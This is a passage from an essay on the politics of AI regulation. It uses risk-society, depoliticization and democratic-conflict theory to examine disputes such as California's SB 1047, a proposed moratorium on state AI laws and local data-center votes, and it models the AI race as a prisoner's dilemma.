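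Some social theory predicts this. In *Risk Society*, Beck (1992) wrote about invisible dangers, such as radioactivity and chemical pollution, that people know about only through science. He argued that once a society recognizes such a danger, "what was until now considered unpolitical becomes political". The public starts to demand a say in product planning and technical equipment, which managers had treated as their own business. Beck expected fights over money and power as well as health, with lawsuits, collapsing markets and officials checking decisions inside the plant. SB 1047 fits his description well, because its supporters wanted the state to judge how carefully a private company had tested its product.

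The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider explained how such disputes grow. In *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957), he argued that a modern society contains billions of potential conflicts and that its institutions stop nearly all of them from developing. A small change in a conflict's intensity, visibility or number of participants can therefore have large consequences. *E. E. Schattschneider*, a handbook chapter on his 1960 book, *The Semi-Sovereign People*, describes the book as being about the struggle between the "privatization" and "socialization" of issues. People losing a private dispute have a reason to bring in bystanders, who may change the result. The pause campaigners did this by turning to legislators, jurors and the public when the companies ignored them.

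One reply is that a warning can precede a conflict without causing it, and warnings of catastrophe started only two of the six disputes. Another is that Beck's work also partly supports the critique. He wrote that handling modern hazards "in the normal terms of risk" is a false but very effective way of legitimizing them. He meant the methods of insurers and accident statisticians, who assume that harm is limited and calculable. On his account, people start to fight over a possible catastrophe when they recognize it, but may stop if they are given a reassuring calculation.

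The cases count against the broad claim that talk of risk suppresses conflict. They are less conclusive about the narrower claim that calculation suppresses it, though SB 1047 is a counterexample, since its threshold of computing operations became one of the main things people argued about.

### What the fights left out

Defenders of the critique can accept all this and reply that their claim was always about the content of the debate. People fought over thresholds and audits, but hardly at all over who should own AI.

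Schattschneider's work also supports this position. He argued that "the definition of alternatives is the supreme instrument of power" because whoever decides what a dispute is about has already decided much of the outcome. California legislators dropped a rule against anticompetitive pricing of computing power with little public argument, and almost nobody discussed the planned public computing cluster. In the parliaments that Chueri and Törnberg studied, speakers hardly ever proposed compensation for people who lose out.

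Beck showed how a technical debate can hide such questions. In 1985, he notes, a German council of environmental experts reported that the population's exposure to lead was not dangerous "on average". Beck replied that if two men have two apples and one man eats both, they have eaten one each on average. The council's figure could be correct while some children lived with a deadly dose. An estimate of AI's danger to "humanity" has the same defect. Suppose AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone and is almost certain to move income from employees to shareholders. The first danger is the same for everybody, but the shift in income makes some people richer and others poorer. A debate about the 1 percent alone leaves out that shift.

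The critique is weakest in its claim that risk language keeps ownership out of the debate over AI. Americans seldom debate who should own any large industry, so ownership might have been missing whatever words people used. To blame risk language, critics would need to show that people argue more about the ownership of a technology that few call catastrophic, such as social media. The studies of AI politics discussed so far do not make that comparison. Some of the evidence also counts against the critics. Alex Bores campaigned on catastrophic risk and the distribution of AI's profits together, and participants in the 2025 focus groups treated job loss as a private problem for reasons unrelated to extinction.

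The line between technical and economic questions is also less clear than the critics suggest. A revenue threshold determines which companies bear the cost of a law, and a liability rule determines who pays after a disaster. Both involve money and power, though they are narrower questions than ownership. The critics describe the content of the disputes fairly accurately, but they have not shown that risk language made the disputes so narrow.

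### Party conflict and real choice

A more radical defense is that conflict between parties is often not a political choice. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe argues that democracy needs adversaries, people who offer voters incompatible projects while accepting one another's right to fight for them. If the main parties agree on the essentials, elections decide little.

The geographer Erik Swyngedouw, who draws on Mouffe and the philosopher Slavoj Žižek, applies this idea to climate change. In *The Non-political Politics of Climate Change* (2013), he argues that people may disagree about which technologies to use, how to manage them and how urgently to act, but not about the economic order that produces the emissions. His main example is the carbon market. Governments reduced complex questions about energy, growth and consumption to one gas, put a price on it and let people trade it. Trade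 in carbon futures and options on the European exchange grew from nothing in 2005 to more than 3 billion tons by June 2010.

The figure of 10^26 operations is open to the same complaint, because it turns an argument about an industry into one about a number. On Swyngedouw's reasoning, even bitter disagreement between Republicans and Democrats about audits would matter little as long as both assumed that a few private companies would go on building the technology.

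Researchers on climate politics have disagreed for years about whether politicization is a problem. *The politicization of climate change* (Pepermans and Maeseele, 2016) distinguishes two camps. The larger one sees politicization as a barrier to climate action and looks for ways of communicating that build consensus. The other sees the consensus itself as the problem, because it has closed down democratic debate, which this camp wants to reopen. Pepermans and Maeseele side with the second camp.

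The camps disagree partly because they mean different things by "political." *Opposing positions dividing interactions and hostile affect* (2024), an article on climate polarization, observes that researchers often treat opposing beliefs about climate change as proof that the issue has been politicized. But people can be polarized over whether the climate is warming and hardly discuss what their country should do about it. Something similar could happen with AI if the parties disagreed about whether the danger is real and left everything else to the companies.

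*The politics of the "post-political"* answers Swyngedouw's side of the debate. It accepts the criticism of technocratic management but argues that the diagnosis of a "post-political" age "serves to narrow our political imagination", because people who believe it stop noticing chances for change. It prefers the theorist Sheldon Wolin's idea of "fugitive" democracy, which appears at particular moments and then fades. Wendler (2022), in *Politicization of climate change*, likewise finds that climate controversies come in cycles rather than simply growing more intense.

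The local votes on data centers look like such a moment, since residents decided whether a company could build, which is more than a management detail. Party competition also gave Texas voters a real choice about how fast companies can expand. They elected a governor who promises a moratorium over one who had wanted the state to be the center of AI development, though neither candidate proposed to change who owns the companies.

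### When conflict and delegation feed each other

All these positions treat politicization and depoliticization as opposites, so that more of one means less of the other. *When Politics Fails*, a conference paper by Flinders and Wood (2013), argues that each can produce the other. It uses "hyper-democracy" for the growing pressure on elected leaders from constant scrutiny and demands, and "hyper-depoliticization" for the leaders' response, which is to hand more and more decisions to unelected people. Citizens then resent those people and press harder, and the leaders hand over even more decisions.

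Flinders and Wood built this argument from a disagreement among other scholars. The philosopher Philip Pettit defends delegation with the example of criminal sentencing. He argues that an appointed body would serve the common good better because a politician can always win votes by demanding harsher punishment after a horrible crime. Alasdair Roberts, who studies public administration, replies that a law declaring a body independent does not make it so. He notes that governments had handed much of economic policy to experts and markets, but took it back within two years of the crisis that began in 2007. The legal scholar Edward Rubin adds that politicians must keep defending a decision to delegate, which restarts the argument over it.

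The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws is the best example among the six cases. The attempt to take decisions away from state legislatures drew governors and attorneys general into the dispute within weeks. Flinders and Wood also describe a "rule of rescue", borrowed from medical ethics, by which politicians intervene in a crisis even if they had promised to stay out. President Trump called fears about AI a hoax, but two weeks later he gathered executives to sign a safety accord.

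California only partly fits the spiral. After the conflict over SB 1047, Governor Newsom turned to academic experts, as the theory predicts. But their report did not provoke a backlash, and the next bill passed with less of a fight. The accord is also weak evidence, because the federal inquiry began before the signing, although it was disclosed a day after. Flinders and Wood call their own paper little more than an initial statement. *Depoliticisation, governance and political participation* (2022) makes the milder and more defensible claim that both processes are happening at once.

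Wamsley (2025) objects on different grounds, arguing in *Revisiting the theoretical foundations of depoliticisation* that researchers have studied particular tactics so closely that they have neglected the wider political and economic setting. He regards the backlash against rule by experts as a symptom of a general crisis of representation in capitalist democracies. If he is right, much of the anger about AI has little to do with AI. Voters' concern about government corruption in the 2026 exit poll is consistent with his view, but people have complained about corruption in many elections.

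### Opponents of regulation

It is also possible that AI became political mostly because of opponents of regulation, not risk researchers. They put a moratorium into the president's budget bill, threatened states with the loss of broadband money and started the first large super PAC on AI. Trump called Anthropic a radical left company. On this account, catastrophic risk had previously been a specialist concern with support in both parties and little opposition.

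The order of events does not quite support this. Industry groups were responding to bills such as SB 1047, which safety advocates had sponsored, and residents had opposed data centers without waiting for either side.

The opponents also mostly tried to make the subject less political. Schattschneider wrote that one of the surest ways to stop a conflict is "simply to provide no arena for it", and preemption would have closed up to fifty arenas at once. The industry's super PACs ran advertisements that did not mention AI. These efforts attracted attention because they failed, or because the other side could see who was behind them. Trump's attack on Anthropic is the clearest exception, since he deliberately gave a company's position a party label.

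It is fairer to hold both sides responsible. Supporters of regulation took the subject to legislatures, and opponents made it a national fight and began to associate it with a party.

### What would count against each position

Each position is useful only if its defenders can say what would change their minds.

| Position | What would count against it | What the cases contain |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings increased conflict | Less conflict in places that heard more warnings, other things being equal | No such comparison |
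| The conflict left out ownership | A legislature that came close to public ownership or profit-sharing because of arguments about risk | A few proposals, no close vote |
| Party conflict offered no real choice | An election that changed whether or how fast companies could build | Texas comes closest |
| Conflict and delegation feed each other | Delegation followed by lasting calm | California from 2024 to 2025, though the calm was brief |
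| Opponents of regulation made AI political | Serious conflict that began before they organized | SB 1047 and many local data center disputes |

Three of these positions have a version that no evidence could refute, and Swyngedouw comes close to holding one. In *Illiberal Climate Populism* he argues that most mainstream climate discourse, "as well as many radical" kinds, belongs to the same process of post-politicization. He repeated the claim in a lecture summarized in ECPS's *The Climate Deadlock and the Unbearable Lightness of Climate Populism* (2025). If agreement, managed disagreement and radical protest can all be signs of depoliticization, very little could count as evidence against his claim. He can avoid this problem because he has also said that what is missing is open dispute about the economic and political order behind the emissions. A critic of AI policy who adopts his argument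 should name the equivalent in advance, such as a party with a chance of power that campaigns to take frontier developers into public ownership.

The claim that conflict and delegation form a spiral cannot be refuted if its defenders set no time limit, because they could describe any quiet year as a pause and any new dispute as the expected return of conflict. To test the claim, they would have to predict who will react to an act of delegation, and roughly when.

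The claim that opponents of regulation made AI political has a similar weakness, because either side can blame the other by choosing a convenient starting date. The claim becomes testable when its defenders pick a measure, such as the first party-line vote or the first campaign advertisement, and keep to it.

### A race no one can leave

Structural risk needs separate treatment because people draw opposite conclusions from the same description of it, that AI developers are in a race no one can leave. David Sacks used a version of this description to argue that the United States could not risk state regulation while China was competing. The Future of Life Institute used another in 2023 to argue that governments should impose a pause.

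Putting numbers on the prisoner's dilemma shows how both can start from the same facts. Two developers each choose to race or go slowly, and the numbers stand for how good the result is for each.

| | The other goes slowly | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| You go slowly | 3 for you, 3 for the other | 0 for you, 4 for the other |
| You race | 4 for you, 0 for the other | 1 for you, 1 for the other |

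Each developer gains a point by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1 point each, though each would have got 3 if both had gone slowly. In this sense neither can leave the race.

Stopping alone is therefore a bad idea, but a treaty could change the payoffs. If it imposed a penalty worth 2 points on anyone who races, racing against a slow rival would bring 2 instead of 4, which is worse than the 3 for going slowly. Racing against another racer would bring minus 1, which is worse than the 0 for going slowly. Going slowly would then be the better choice in both situations. Any penalty above 1 point would be enough if inspectors always caught cheats, but if they caught only one in ten, the penalty would have to exceed 10. Much of the disagreement about a treaty is therefore about whether anyone could detect secret training runs, and it is possible to gather evidence on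 that question.

Values matter too. Someone who expects great benefits from AI and little danger might give 3 points to a world where both race and 2 to one where both go slowly. This person is not trapped and has no reason to want a treaty. People who say that a race leaves them no choice may be trapped or may prefer to race, and we can't tell which from that phrase alone.

The best way to test a speaker's appeal to the AI race is to ask what they would do if everyone else agreed to slow down. One of the hunger strikers outside Google DeepMind put almost exactly this question to Demis Hassabis, and Zvi Mowshowitz put another form of it to Dario Amodei. Speakers who would accept such an agreement, and who say which governments or companies could bring it about, are describing the race as something people can choose to change. If they would refuse, they are using the race to defend a preference.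 Refusing may be reasonable, but the race is then no longer much of an excuse, and they should give their other reasons.

Schattschneider thought that strong conflicts push aside weaker ones, and that nationalism was the strongest of all. Rivalry with China can therefore displace a domestic dispute about who profits from AI, even if nobody intends it. It has not fully done so in the United States, where most voters in one 2026 poll chose stricter AI rules over keeping the country's lead.

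### Is it good for AI to become political?

The depoliticization critique assumes that taking AI out of politics would be bad. Some researchers who worry about catastrophe have instead feared that politicizing AI would be harmful. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (2020), by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, lists politicization as a source of risk. Krueger's later advice on LessWrong to avoid subjects that become "too political" fits this concern.

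If opposition to safety rules became part of one party's identity, its leaders might reject a cheap precaution just because the other party had proposed it. For this reason, some safety advocates wanted to keep the issue quiet. They suggested settling standards among experts before the parties took sides, keeping some distance from disputes about discrimination, and passing bills while voters were paying attention to something else. They cited the protection of the ozone layer, which governments treated largely as a technical problem with a clear solution.

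Pettit's defense of delegation gives this strategy a principled basis. Politicians might compete to propose the most dramatic response to an AI disaster, as he fears they do after a terrible crime, and a calmer body might choose a better one. A quiet approach can also produce agreement, as it did on Idaho's pretrial software bill, though the resulting law was weaker.

But low visibility helps anyone who already has access to the people writing a bill, and those with access may not want safety rules. The ten-year moratorium passed the House when few people had noticed it and failed in the Senate after its opponents heard about it. Safety advocates would have done badly if it had stayed unnoticed.

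Democratic theorists make a more basic objection. *Rethinking political contestation over climate change* (2015) argues that disagreement makes collective action more likely, since people can make creative decisions only when they have real alternatives to choose between. It adds that democratic institutions must keep the disagreement from turning violent. Swyngedouw goes further and argues that a decision to reshape the environment always favors some people over others, so only political argument can justify it, not an appeal to nature. As an example of where appeals to nature can lead, he quotes the scientist James Lovelock, who wondered whether a climate emergency might require suspending democratic government.

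This objection applies with some force to AI. The FRONTIER Act would have private verifiers judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose two experts agree that a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster and a good chance of curing a disease. They can still disagree about whether to release it, and their training doesn't settle the matter. The people who would bear the risk have at least as good a claim to decide as the people who measured it. They may decide badly, but a government that asks them can give the losing side a reason to accept the result.

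But conflict within one country cannot supply all the legitimacy needed. Beck pointed out that the victims of a nuclear accident include people born years later and far away. The same would be true of an AI disaster, and most of its victims would have no vote in American elections. The argument for public conflict therefore also supports international negotiation, where more of them would at least have a government to speak for them.

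How people argue also matters. In a blog post, Flinders complains that modern democracy has too much shallow and aggressive politics and too little active citizenship, and he asks for "less shouting and more listening". Much of the fear of politicization among safety advocates is a fear of partisan polarization, and the evidence on that is mildly encouraging. Attention and participation grew a great deal between 2023 and 2026, while the parties' views on safety rules stayed fairly close. This may not last, because party leaders have more to gain by disagreeing about AI as more voters care about it, and the gap in trust between Republicans and Democrats has already opened.

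Safety advocates can no longer keep AI out of politics by staying silent, because it is already a campaign issue. They may still influence whether the debate also covers catastrophic risk and whether voters have more than one answer to choose from.
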